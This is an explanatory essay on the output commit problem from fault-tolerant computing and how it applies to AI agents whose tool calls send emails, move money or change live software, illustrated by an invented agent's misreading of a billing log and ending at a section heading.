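# The output commit problem for AI agents: when to let an action leave the system

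## Why output cannot be recalled, and what that means for AI agents

The output commit problem comes from fault-tolerant computing, the study of how to keep systems correct when parts of them fail. Many systems recover from a failure by returning to an earlier saved state, but they cannot take back anything they have sent since then to a person, a bank or another firm's server. So somebody has to decide when each output may leave. Researchers studying computers that crash concluded that an output must wait until the state that produced it can be recovered. AI agents now send email, move money and change live software, and they can also fail in a way that this research left aside, by making a wrong decision that nobody notices for a while.

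An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent takes on a task, works through it using tools, and ends with an answer or an action. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request, for instance to send a given text to a given address. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Some tool calls only fetch information, while others have external effects, which are changes to the outside world. The outside world here means everything that receives the system's output and does not roll back when the system does. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper about restoring agents from saved states, gives the examples of transferring money, provisioning cloud resources and deleting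 customer data.

Agents of this kind are now a consumer product. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. Dots required a $100 plan until December 2, 2026, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

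### What a restore reaches

Suppose an agent sends an email at 10:05, and at 10:10 its operator rolls the agent back to its 10:00 checkpoint, a saved state from which it can restart. The checkpoint may include the conversation so far, the agent's files and its running processes, but it does not include the recipient's mailbox, which is on a computer the operator does not control. The rollback therefore returns the agent to its 10:00 state but leaves the email in the mailbox.

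Worse, the agent no longer has any record of having sent the message, so it may well send it again in slightly different words. *ACRFence* collects reports of such side effects from 12 frameworks for building agents. In one, CrewAI, a whole team of agents ran twice and resent its emails. Google warns in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit that the rewind function does not undo effects outside the system.

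Even inside the operator's own machines, a rollback has several layers, and it is easy to restore one and forget the rest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the last few turns from the model's prompt does not reverse a file write or a network request that has already gone out. A checkpoint of the whole system can restore files and processes. Other layers are the agent's long-term memory and the intermediate results that the model's server keeps to save time. The paper cites an audit in which such leftovers from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. An operator with access to all the layers can in principle fix these engineering faults, but restoring every layer would not recall an email that has already been sent.

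Even if an agent saves its state right next to the send, its record may not match what it sent, because one operation has to happen first and a crash can fall between them. If the agent sends first, the crash leaves an email with no record. If it saves first, the crash leaves a record of an email that never went out. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested both orders on workflows that made payments, sent messages and created or updated resources. It injected a failure between the two operations and relied on the framework's own mechanism for recovery. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases with the action first and in 93 with the record first, so the order made practically no difference.

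Newer recovery systems for agents define more clearly what they can and cannot recover, but none of those compared in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) removes the need to reconcile with outside services after an effect has left the system. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works relevant to agents with lasting state and found them concentrated on how agents accumulate and retrieve information, with much less on recovery. They call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's state.

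### The printer and the cash machine

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the classical statement of the problem with two examples: a printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed to a customer.

Suppose computer A sends a message to computer B in the same system, then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint taken before it sent the message. B now holds a message that, according to A's state, A never sent. No correct run of the system could produce that combination, so B must also roll back to a point before the message arrived. These rollbacks are a nuisance and can spread from machine to machine, but they make the system consistent again. But the system cannot roll back a recipient outside it, such as a bank customer. If a cash machine pays out $100 and the computer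 behind it crashes before saving any record of the withdrawal, the account will show its full balance after recovery even though the customer has the money.

Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. The output commit is the decision that this condition holds and the output may be sent. The bank still can't recall the cash, but it no longer needs to, because no later crash can return the computer to a state in which the withdrawal had not happened.

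Input poses a similar problem, because the customer may not type the same request again after a crash. A common remedy is to save each input before the program processes it.

Elnozahy and colleagues measure the overhead of this kind of safety in two ways. The first is delay, the time between the program issuing an output and the output leaving the system. The second is how much the system itself slows down because of the extra work and waiting needed to make inputs and outputs survive a failure. A program that can do other work while its output waits may have a long delay but hardly any slowdown. Much of the skill in designing logging protocols lies in trading delay against slowdown.

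### Crashes and wrong decisions

All of this assumes fail-stop faults, in which a component halts and the rest of the system detects the halt. In the survey's model, a process that fails stops and loses whatever it had in working memory. The survey expressly excludes other failures, including Byzantine ones, in which a faulty component keeps running and may do anything.

An agent can crash, but it can also misread a document, pick the wrong customer from a list or draw a false conclusion from a true report, and then keep running normally. Every tool accepts its requests because they are well-formed. Such a fault is a silent semantic error, a wrong decision or belief that raises no error message.

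Crash recovery does not protect against the misreading. A checkpoint taken afterward preserves it. Log-based recovery assumes that a process that starts from the same state and receives the same events will produce the same output, so an accurate replay repeats the wrong decision. The state is recoverable in the survey's sense, but the output should never have been sent.

It also becomes much harder to say when the waiting should end. With crashes, the state is safe once the storage device confirms that it has written the necessary records. No comparable signal confirms that an agent's decision was right. An hour without complaints may mean that the decision was sound, or that nobody has looked. Tests and reviews help, but a passed test is evidence only about the things it tests. The right time to stop waiting depends on the detection latency, the time between an error and someone or something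 noticing it, which nobody knows in advance for a particular error.

A check could take the place of the disk's confirmation. *Cordon* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, takes this approach. It releases a task's actions only if the local state is recoverable, the outgoing actions are still waiting, and the task as a whole is valid given what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what policy allows. This adds validity to the old condition of recoverability. Judging validity is now the hard part of the problem, because the decision to release actions is only as trustworthy as the check behind it.

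### An invented example: the release agent

In this invented case, a company sells subscriptions online, and a customer has complained of paying $480 twice. The company gives the complaint to a release agent, an AI agent with permission to change the shop's software, issue refunds, write to customers and post on the company's public page.

The agent opens the billing log and finds two lines for each purchase by 1,200 customers. One line records the bank setting the money aside and the other records the shop collecting it, which is how card payments normally work. The customer who complained had seen both entries in a banking app. The agent wrongly concludes that the shop charged all 1,200 customers twice, and everything it does next would be sensible if that were true.

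| Minute | What happens | Time left until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent misreads the billing log | 40 minutes |
| 5 | It deploys a new version of the shop without the "duplicate" step; the servers report success | 35 minutes |
| 12 | It refunds $480 to the customer who complained; the payment service returns a receipt | 28 minutes |
| 20 | It emails 1,200 customers to say that the company overcharged them and that they can claim a refund | 20 minutes |
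| 30 | It posts a public announcement of the fault and the repair | 10 minutes |
| 40 | An accountant, doing a routine comparison with the bank statement, sees one payment per purchase | 0 minutes |

The detection latency is 40 minutes, and in that time no program has reported an error.

If every action leaves immediately, the accountant finds that all four have already gone out. The software is the easiest to reverse. Staff can quickly restore the old version, but they must then go through 35 minutes of orders for which the shop reserved money and never collected it. The refund requires a compensation, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Here, the company must charge $480 to a customer who was already annoyed. A second email can correct the first, but some of the 1,200 people will have read the first and called their bank, and some will never open the second. Deleting the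 announcement does not remove the copies people have made. The residue is the harm or trace that remains after compensation, and it makes up most of the harm from the email and the announcement.

Suppose the company puts a 40-minute hold on each action, meaning that the system waits 40 minutes after an action is requested before releasing it. The accountant's discovery then comes before any of the four actions has left the system, and the company cancels them all at no cost.

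But the company would have to impose the same hold on every run, including those where the agent has read the log correctly. If the agent can keep working while its actions wait, they leave at minutes 45, 52, 60 and 70, and a job that used to finish at minute 30 finishes at minute 70. To keep working, though, the agent must write an email about a new version that is not yet running. If it has to see each action completed before it prepares the next, the waits add up. With the same working time between actions, the deployment leaves at minute 45, the refund at 92, the email at 140 and the announcement at 190. Each action still waits 40 minutes, but the whole job takes more than six times as long as it did without the hold, which illustrates the survey's distinction between delay and slowdown. The harm from waiting also depends on the action. A customer can wait 40 minutes for a refund without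 much harm, but if the new version had closed a real security hole, attackers would have had 40 more minutes to use it.

The 40-minute figure also comes from hindsight. With a 30-minute hold and an agent that kept working in the meantime, the deployment would have left the system at minute 35, while the other three actions were still waiting. If the accountant had done the comparison the next morning, a hold of roughly this length would have stopped nothing. And if a puzzled reply from one of the 1,200 customers had exposed the mistake, holding the email would have delayed the discovery too.

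### Asking the user

An action can also wait for a person's approval instead of leaving at once or after a fixed time. OpenAI relies on this a good deal in Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises help "before you ask", but in one of its examples the dot notices a lower price for a television and starts a refund request only once the user approves. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot proposes dinner and waits for approval before placing the order. The research that dots do unasked in the background uses read-only tools, and users can set rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, adds that OpenAI designed dots to ask before a payment or a booking and leaves money transfers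 to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

Approval gives the wait a definite end, which it would otherwise lack when an error is silent. How safe this is depends on what the approver checks. At the invented company, a manager asked at minute 12 to approve a $480 refund sees a real customer, a real complaint, the right amount and a plausible reason. The mistake is in the billing log, so a manager who does not open the log will probably approve the refund.

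## How crash-recovery protocols decide when output may leave

The manager who approves the $480 refund has no rule for deciding when the evidence behind it is good enough. Crash-tolerant systems release an output once the records of every earlier event it depends on are in safe storage, so their software has to track those dependencies. An agent's operator needs the same information, but for an agent it isn't enough that every event is on disk.

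Elnozahy and colleagues model a system as a fixed number of processes (running programs) that communicate only by sending each other messages. Whatever a process has written to stable storage survives a crash. Stable storage is often a disk, but it can also be a file system copied across several machines or, if the designers expect only one crash at a time, the memory of another process.

### Checkpoints and the domino effect

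Suppose three processes, P0, P1 and P2, each save a checkpoint whenever it is convenient. P2 crashes and restarts from its latest checkpoint, which it took before sending a certain message to P1. P1 must go back to a checkpoint from before the message arrived, just as computer B had to when computer A crashed. But P1 had sent P0 a message after that checkpoint, so P0 must go back too. P0's rollback can in turn undo the sending of a message that P2 received before its latest checkpoint, and then P2 has to go back further. In the survey's example, this domino effect sends all three processes back to the very beginning after one crash, despite their checkpoints.

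Because of it, a process cannot rely on its own checkpoint when sending output. Even if P0 saved its state a second ago, a crash elsewhere could still force it to discard that state.

Coordinated checkpointing prevents this. In the simplest version, a coordinator signals every process to pause, clear the messages still in transit and save a tentative checkpoint. When all of them have confirmed, it signals them to make the checkpoints permanent and carry on. Because the checkpoints are consistent with one another, no later crash can push any process back past them, and the waiting output can leave. The drawback is that every computer in the system has to save its state before a cash machine can pay anybody.

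Another method, communication-induced checkpointing, lets processes choose when to take checkpoints but attaches a little information to each message. If this information shows that a dangerous pattern may be forming, the receiver takes a forced checkpoint. In practice, this limits the processes' freedom to choose. In one study the survey describes, they took at least twice as many forced checkpoints as voluntary ones, at times that were hard to predict. Processes also still have to coordinate to send output.

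### Logging what a process could not compute again

A checkpoint uses a lot of resources because it copies the state of a process, including much that the process could recompute. Logging protocols save much less between checkpoints because they record only events that cannot be predicted from the process's state.

The survey divides a process's run into state intervals. Each interval begins with an unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message or an input from a user, and everything up to the next such event follows mechanically from it. Sending a message is predictable, because the program and its earlier inputs determine what it will send and when. The theory depends on the piecewise-deterministic assumption that the system can identify every unpredictable event and record enough about it to repeat it exactly.

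The record of an event is called its determinant. The lecture slides *Rollback-Recovery* list four parts for the determinant of a message's arrival: the sender, the receiver, the message's position among those the sender has sent, and its position among those the receiver has received. The sender, for instance, can store the text of the message separately.

A message's position in the order of arrival matters as much as its text. For example, an account might hold $50 while two messages are on their way, one depositing $100 and the other withdrawing $100. The process pays the withdrawal if the deposit arrives first and refuses it otherwise. A recovery system that had kept both messages but not their order could replay the withdrawal first and refuse it, after the customer had left with the cash.

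To recover, a process loads its latest usable checkpoint and replays the logged events in their original order, passing through the same states and sending the same messages as before. Replay stops at the first event whose determinant is missing, so any determinants saved for later events are no help. The survey calls a state interval stable when the determinant of its opening event is in stable storage. It calls the interval recoverable only when there is enough information to replay the whole run up to it, and output must come from a recoverable interval.

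An orphan is a process that survives a crash but whose state depends on an event that nobody can reproduce. Its memory is intact, but it has to roll back because, for the rest of the system, that event may never have happened.

### The no-orphans condition

The survey states the condition for avoiding orphans with three terms. Depend(e) is the set of processes that event e has affected: the one where it occurred and any that it could have influenced since, directly or through a chain of messages. Log(e) is the set of processes that hold a copy of e's determinant in working memory. Stable(e) is true once the determinant is in stable storage. The condition is then:

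For every event e, if Stable(e) is false, then Depend(e) ⊆ Log(e).

Until the record of an event is in stable storage, every process the event has affected must hold its own copy of the record.

This condition is both necessary and sufficient to rule out orphans, whichever processes crash. If every process holding a copy crashes, then every process that the event affected has crashed too, so no survivor depends on the event. The restarted processes may go through that part of the run differently without contradicting any survivor's state. But if an affected process has no copy and all the processes that do have one crash together, the record is lost and the affected process becomes an orphan.

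The rule for output follows from the same formula. The survey treats the outside world as a special process that never fails, cannot roll back and takes no part in recovery. Once a cash machine has paid a customer, the outside world belongs to Depend(e) for every event e that led to the payment. It never belongs to Log(e), because it does not store determinants. So before the machine dispenses the cash, either Stable(e) must be true for all those events or a checkpoint in stable storage must already include their effects.

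### One output under three kinds of logging

The logging protocols in the survey differ in when they do this work, and a case from the survey shows the difference. P0 wants to send an output, and these are the events behind it:

1. P2 receives messages m2 and m5, and then sends m6 to P1.
2. P1 receives m6 and sends m7 to P0. P1 also has a checkpoint, D, that includes the receipt of m6.
3. P0, which received m4 earlier, now receives m7 and produces its output.

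Under optimistic logging, each process keeps new determinants in working memory and writes them to stable storage in the background, assuming the writes will finish before anything crashes. This lets processes continue without waiting during normal work. Before sending output, P0 must make sure that no crash can undo the chain of events that led to it. P0 must write its records of m4 and m7 and ask P2 to write its records of m2 and m5. P1 has nothing to write, presumably because checkpoint D already covers the messages it received. The output can leave once P2 has confirmed.

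If P2 crashes before it has written the record of m5, it can no longer guarantee that it will send the same m6, so P1 must undo the receipt of m6. P1's newest checkpoint, D, includes m6, so P1 has to return to an older one. P0 must then undo the receipt of m7. All three processes lose work, but if the output was a cash payment, the cash is still in the machine and the customer sees only a delay. Optimistic logging can permit orphans, as long as it removes them by the end of recovery, because the output has waited.

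Pessimistic logging assumes that a crash may follow any event. In its strictest form, a process writes each event's determinant to stable storage before the event may affect the computation. In the survey's notation, whenever Stable(e) is false, Depend(e) must be empty. P2 therefore writes the determinants of m2 and m5 before it sends m6, and P0 writes those of m4 and m7 before acting on those messages, so P0 can release the output at once. A milder form lets an event affect the process where it happened before its determinant is written, as long as that process writes the determinant before it communicates with anyone else. P0 could then write the determinants of m4 and m7 in a single operation just before the output. In both forms, P0 can release the output without help from P2.

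Pessimistic logging makes processes wait for storage repeatedly, even for messages that never lead to any output. But recovery is simple, because a crashed process restarts from its own latest checkpoint while the others carry on. Elnozahy and colleagues report that, for this reason, every commercial implementation of message logging they knew of was pessimistic.

Causal logging avoids most of the waiting by sending determinants along with ordinary messages. When P2 sends m6, it attaches its determinants for m2 and m5. P1 stores them, adds its own and passes them all on with m7. When P0 is ready to produce output, it has a copy of every determinant it needs that is not yet in stable storage. It writes them there and sends the output without coordinating with other processes. If P2 crashes in the meantime, P0 can supply the order in which P2 must replay its messages.

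This always keeps Depend(e) inside Log(e), so orphans never arise, but messages grow and recovery becomes complicated. A process can limit this growth by sending only the records the receiver lacks. Designers who need to survive at most f crashes can also count a determinant as stable once f + 1 machines hold it in memory, since f crashes cannot destroy every copy. With f = 1, P2's record of m5 becomes stable as soon as P1 receives m6. P0's record of m7 is still only in P0's memory, so P0 must copy it to one other machine before the output can leave.

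### Six protocol families compared

One row of a table in the survey summarizes how the protocols handle output. In a draft, Elnozahy and colleagues ranked the protocols by speed in that row. In the version published in 2002, most of the entries instead give the coordination a process needs before it can release output.

| Protocol family | Output commit, draft | Output commit, published version |
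|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated checkpointing | Not possible | Not possible |
| Coordinated checkpointing | Very slow | Global coordination required |
| Communication-induced checkpointing | Very slow | Global coordination required |
| Optimistic logging | Slow | Global coordination required |
| Causal logging | Fast | Local decision |
| Pessimistic logging | Fastest | Local decision |

The two versions are compatible, but both are incomplete. The published entries group optimistic logging with the checkpointing methods, although P0 in the example only had to get four small records written, while a coordinated checkpoint saves the state of every process. The draft's speeds leave out the overhead before output. Pessimistic logging is "fastest" at the moment of output because the processes have been waiting for storage all along.

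"Not possible" is also a little too strong. According to the text of the published survey, uncoordinated checkpointing is unsuitable for frequent output because the processes would have to coordinate to find a state that no crash can undo. They could do so, but their checkpointing would no longer be uncoordinated in any useful sense.

Measurements from 1994 support most of the draft's ranking. In *On the Use and Implementation of Message Logging*, Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel timed the release of output from four scientific programs running on 16 networked workstations. With coordinated checkpointing, release took 1.21 seconds plus 1.3 seconds per megabyte of checkpoint. By this formula, a full checkpoint of their largest program, which occupied 35.1 megabytes across all the machines, would delay an output by about 47 seconds. With causal logging, release took 0.05 seconds regardless of program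 size.

Optimistic logging came in between. It took 0.02 seconds, plus 0.038 seconds per process involved and 1.3 seconds per megabyte of logged messages. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel then noticed that the last and largest part was unnecessary. A system only has to save the order in which messages arrived before output leaves, because the senders can produce the contents again during recovery. Without saving the contents, an output involving all 16 processes would wait about 0.63 seconds. They did not time pessimistic logging, whose overhead they considered too high without special hardware, so its top ranking is based on reasoning rather than this experiment.

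The same experiment also measured how much fast output slows programs during normal running. One program solved a large system of equations and exchanged far more data than the others. Coordinated checkpoints every two minutes made it 2.0% slower, causal logging made it 5.6% slower, and one of the two versions of optimistic logging made it 9.8% slower. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel concluded that logging suits programs that communicate a lot with the outside world, and that other programs do better with coordinated checkpoints alone. They also combined causal logging with coordinated checkpoints, which kept output fast and reduced the slowdown to 3.8%. The machines are long obsolete and the absolute times mean little now, but designers still have to choose between a delay at each output and a small slowdown in everything else.

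### Running ahead while the output waits

In all of these protocols, the output has to wait until certain records are safe, but the program can keep running. Two later systems used this to let the program run ahead, holding back only what an outsider could see.

In *Rethink the Sync*, Nightingale and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to saving files. An operating system normally offers a program two ways to save. It can report success immediately, while the data is still in memory and would be lost in a power cut, or it can make the program wait until the disk has finished, which is safe but slow. Their file system, xsyncfs, lets the program continue immediately but holds back anything the program displays or sends until the data that output depends on is on the disk. They call this external synchrony because, to an outside observer, the computer looks the same as one that waits for the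 disk on every save.

For this to work, the system has to track dependencies from one program to another. If a program with unsaved data passes something to a second program on the same computer, the second inherits the dependency, and its output has to wait too. The system can also delay writing to the disk until some output depends on it, then write promptly.

Even on tests that used the disk heavily, xsyncfs came within 7% of the speed of the unsafe method and was up to a hundred times faster than the safe one. Output usually waited no longer than it took to commit one batch of changes to the disk, a delay typically too short for a person to notice.

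In 2008, Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Remus*, did something similar for a whole computer. The protected computer is a virtual machine, meaning a computer simulated in software, so that other software can copy its complete state. Remus works in a cycle that it can repeat up to 40 times a second:

1. It pauses the virtual machine briefly and copies whatever has changed in memory since the last round.
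2. The machine resumes at once, while Remus sends the copy to a backup computer.
3. When the backup has received everything, it sends an acknowledgment.
4. Remus releases the network traffic that the machine produced before the pause.

The machine is therefore always slightly ahead of the output that outsiders have seen. If it fails, the backup takes over from the last complete copy. The unreleased traffic disappears, which looks like a short network fault to the people connected to the machine. When Cully and colleagues cut the network at each stage of the cycle, the backup took over within about a second, and nothing that outsiders had seen was lost.

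Remus does not log or replay events. After a failure, the backup may do something different from what the first machine did in its last few milliseconds, which is harmless because nobody saw what the first machine did in that time. This is useful for agents, whose behavior also varies from run to run, because a restarted system can take a different course as long as no output has left.

Remus delayed output longer than xsyncfs did. In a test with a web server, average latency fell from 100 milliseconds at a target of 10 checkpoints a second to 43 milliseconds at a target of 40, though Remus could not reach the higher target because the server changed its memory too quickly. Compiling the Linux kernel, a long calculation with little outside communication, took 31% longer at 10 checkpoints a second and 103% longer at 40. The web server ran at slightly more than a quarter of its normal performance,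 and Cully and colleagues attribute the additional loss largely to the delay on its output.

In this web server test, the client's next step often depended on the last reply, so the delays added up. Delays also added up for the invented release agent when it had to see each action completed before preparing the next.

### When the logged event is a mistake

Both systems and the logging protocols protect against lost state. Cully and colleagues state that Remus does not aim to recover from software errors and will copy an application's errors to the backup. A method that preserves the whole state without interpreting it can hardly leave the errors out.

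The theory does fit AI agents in one important respect, because a language model's reply is an unpredictable event in the survey's sense. The model calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and the surrounding software usually picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Logging the reply is simple because the software only has to save the text.

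The survey also sorts the requests that a program makes to its operating system into three kinds, according to how recovery should handle them. Some, such as a request for the user's name, always return the same answer and need no log. Others, such as a request for the time of day, return an answer that may change, so the system logs the answer and supplies it during replay without repeating the request. The third kind, such as a request for memory, changes the program's surroundings, and the system must carry it out again because the crash has wiped out its effects.

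A call to a model, like a request for the time of day, can return a different answer when repeated, so the recovery software should supply the saved reply. If it calls the model again, the agent may act differently from the run that produced its earlier output, and the piecewise-deterministic assumption no longer holds. The software should also supply the saved result of a call that sends an email, even though that call changes the outside world, because a crash does not undo an email already sent.

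Suppose the company with the release agent does all of this correctly. Before the refund leaves at minute 12, its software has saved the customer's complaint, the contents of the billing log, the model's reply, and the servers' report that the deployment succeeded. If the agent's computer crashes at minute 13, the replay restores everything, including the model's false conclusion that the shop charged people twice, and the agent then prepares the email to 1,200 customers. Every output came from a recoverable state, and the no-orphans condition held throughout.

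Careful logging can even make a restart less likely to correct the mistake. If the software discarded the model's reply and asked for a new one, the model might read the billing log correctly the second time, though it might also repeat the mistake. An exact replay removes the chance of a correct reading because it is designed to reproduce whatever happened.

For agents, the output rule therefore needs a stronger condition. Under the restatement proposed here, which does not come from the survey, an output may leave when every event it depends on has been logged and someone or something has checked each one. In the survey's style, Stable(e) and Checked(e) must both be true for every event e that the output depends on. Logging is still necessary because agents crash too and a reviewer needs the record to check the events.

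In the release agent's case, the model's reading of the billing log was the event that needed checking. The deployment, the refund, the email and the announcement all depended on it, so one comparison with the bank statement would have settled all four. The manager who approved the refund checked only the output, but the mistake was in an earlier event that the refund depended on.

The new condition is much harder to meet than the old one. The survey's Depend(e) covers everything that event e could have influenced, whether or not it did. In crash recovery, this caution adds little overhead, because an unnecessary record takes up only a few bytes. But an agent's model usually receives much of the earlier conversation with each new request, so by the same standard an email may depend on hundreds of earlier replies and tool results. Nobody will check them all with equal care, so the operator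 has to decide which ones matter, and may decide wrongly. Even a conclusion that passed a check may later turn out to be false.

The operator also has to decide when to check, and the older protocols are a fair guide. A pessimistic operator would have had someone compare the billing log with the bank statement before the agent did anything else, which makes every run slower. An optimistic operator would have let the agent prepare all four actions and done the comparison before releasing any of them. If the comparison failed, the company would lose up to half an hour of the agent's work. The same choice arises in Remus, but a failure there rarely loses more than a tenth of a second of work.

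## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be held or undone

An operator who cannot check every earlier event with equal care can still work out beforehand which actions would do lasting harm if a check missed something. The operator can sort tools by whether anyone can reverse their effects and whether their release can wait. Holding an easily reversed action for 40 minutes slows the agent for little benefit, but an irreversible action can only be stopped before it leaves the system.

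### The classes of effect

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs between an agent and its tools and sorts actions by whether they can be held or undone. For each tool, a programmer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the resources a call uses, assigns the call's effect to a class and supplies an undo step if there is one. The class determines when the tool runs.

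| Class | Example | When the tool runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | When the task commits | Atomix discards the stored change |
| Reversible | Updating a database record | Immediately | Atomix runs the undo step |
| Reversible at a cost | Making a refundable purchase | Immediately | Atomix runs the undo step, and a loss such as a fee remains |
| Irreversible and gated | Sending an email or a bank transfer | When the task commits | Nothing has left |
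| Idempotent with a known outcome | Requesting a payment under an idempotency key | Immediately | The adapter has no undo step of its own |

In one Atomix example, an agent books a holiday. Atomix reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email. The agent receives a notice that the email is queued, then continues. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

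Unlike the other classes, the idempotent class describes whether an action can be repeated safely. An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving service carry it out at most once, so an agent that crashes and repeats the request does not pay twice. The key helps little when the decision itself was wrong. In the invented case, it would ensure that the customer received $480 only once, but the customer should not have received it at all. It is safer to record idempotence separately and still ask whether anyone can reverse the payment. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, likewise argue that the properties of a tool do not fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible.

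They also describe a case missing from the table, in which an agent negotiates for a user. The agent cannot learn how the other side will react until it sends an offer, so it could never finish the task if it held the offer until the end. If the offer is also binding, it has to be checked before the agent sends it, or a person has to send it.

### Older definitions of an undoable action

Most of these classes come from database research. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides actions into unprotected, protected and real ones. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need not be undone. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, if the larger job fails. Real actions, such as those of cash dispensers and airplane wings, cannot be undone, so the system must defer them until the job commits.

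Gray saw that this division did not fit a travel agency. Each booking is a finished transaction for the airline or hotel, and the agency can reverse it only with another transaction. He therefore added a fourth kind of action, which the system undoes by running a compensating transaction whose details it has logged in advance. As a last resort, he wrote, the compensating transaction could be a message asking a human for help.

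Gray's real actions correspond to Atomix's gated class, and his compensated bookings correspond to its reversible class. But "reversible" in Atomix is a weaker guarantee than "protected" in Gray's system, which hid protected updates from other transactions until the job committed. A hotel sees a reversible reservation immediately and may turn away another guest before the agent cancels it.

Planning theory, the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, has a stricter definition. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as a set of facts and write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. Given a set of states S, action a is uniformly S-reversible if there is one sequence of actions π such that, for every s in S where a is possible, π is possible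 in a[s] and

π[a[s]] = s.

In other words, the same undo sequence must restore the exact starting state from wherever the agent began.

Whether a tool is reversible can depend on S, the set of states it may be called in. Suppose a shop has a single setting and a tool that turns it on, whether or not it was on before. Turning the setting off afterwards restores the original state only if it was off before the call. The shop is in the same state after the call in both cases, so no single sequence of actions can undo both. The tool is therefore reversible in states where the setting is off, but not in general, unless the system saved the old value.

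The definition also covers only the facts included in the description. If the description contained only the shop's own accounts, the $480 refund would count as perfectly reversible, because a new charge would restore the balance and the description would omit the customer's reaction.

### A procedure for classifying a tool

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a system that blocks hard-to-undo tool calls, includes a list of questions for the person who labels the tools, who works down it and stops at the first match. The first question is whether another tool exactly undoes this one, and a later question is whether the tool sends something to the outside. A tool that cancels an order and also emails the customer could therefore match the first question, because the shop can reinstate the order, and nobody would record the email.

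The procedure below combines this list with Atomix's two questions, but puts the question about outsiders first. It is a synthesis, not a published standard. The operator goes through the procedure once for each tool, before the agent may use that tool.

1. List everything a call can change and who can see each change, assuming the most far-reaching arguments the tool accepts. If the list is empty, the tool is read-only, though such labels are sometimes wrong.
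2. If no outsider can see a change, and the system can store it until the task is finished, the effect is bufferable. If the system must make the change immediately but can save the old value, it is reversible.
3. If outsiders can see the change, name the action that would undo it and what would remain afterward. If nothing would remain, the effect is reversible. If a known and tolerable loss would remain, it is reversible at a cost. Otherwise it is irreversible. An undo step that needs an outsider's consent does not count unless they have agreed to it in advance.
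4. Ask whether an irreversible call can wait. If so, gate it. If not, require a check or a person's approval before the agent makes it.
5. Record separately whether the service accepts an idempotency key and reports the outcome.
6. If a tool has several effects, use the most severe class. If any answer is missing, treat the tool as irreversible.

This gives the following classes for the release agent's actions, all of which can wait.

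| Action | Who sees it, and how soon | What undoes it | Residue | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the new version | Shoppers, from the next order | Restoring the old version | Orders for which the shop never collected the money | Reversible at a cost |
| Refund $480 | The payment service immediately, the customer once the bank shows it | A new charge, if the customer allows it | An annoyed customer, and perhaps an unpaid $480 | Irreversible and gated |
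| Email 1,200 customers | The recipients, within minutes | Nothing; a second email can correct it | Calls to banks, and people who read only the first email | Irreversible and gated |
| Post the announcement | Anyone, as soon as it is online | Deletion, for people who have not seen it | Copies, and readers who never see a correction | Irreversible and gated |

The effects that remain after an action is undone include what other people did in response. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse what the supplier did. Similarly, if a customer has already called the bank about a double charge that never happened, that call can't be undone.

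### When the same tool changes class

The same email tool can send a reminder to the agent's own mailbox or a false warning to 1,200 customers, so a fixed label for the tool will be wrong for one of them. In Atomix, the adapter therefore works out the class from the arguments of each call. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a similar rule in a business system with 85 tools. Each tool starts with a risk level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The level rises by one for each of several conditions, including if the call affects more than ten entities, has a batch of more than five items, overwrites published content or has no undo path. It falls by one if the call affects a single entity. A call that reaches level 2 needs approval.

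Suppose the email tool starts at level 1. A reminder to the agent's own mailbox, which the agent can delete, drops to level 0 and is sent immediately. The message to 1,200 customers gains three levels but is capped at the maximum of 3. The rule's weakness is that it lets an email to one journalist go out at level 1 without approval, because the email gains a level for being impossible to undo and loses one for having a single recipient.

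An action's class can also change over time. An announcement is almost as easy to withdraw as a draft until somebody reads it. The deployment gradually becomes harder to undo because every order adds to the cleanup. Atomix runs reversible actions immediately, so it would release the new version at minute 5. That works well for the failures its designers tested, such as tool errors and timeouts, which usually appear while the task is still open. But nobody notices the misread billing log until 35 minutes after the deployment. For silent errors, an operator should ask whether an action will still be reversible when somebody is likely to notice the mistake. The answer depends partly on how long banks and other services allow for a reversal.

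### Who assigns the class

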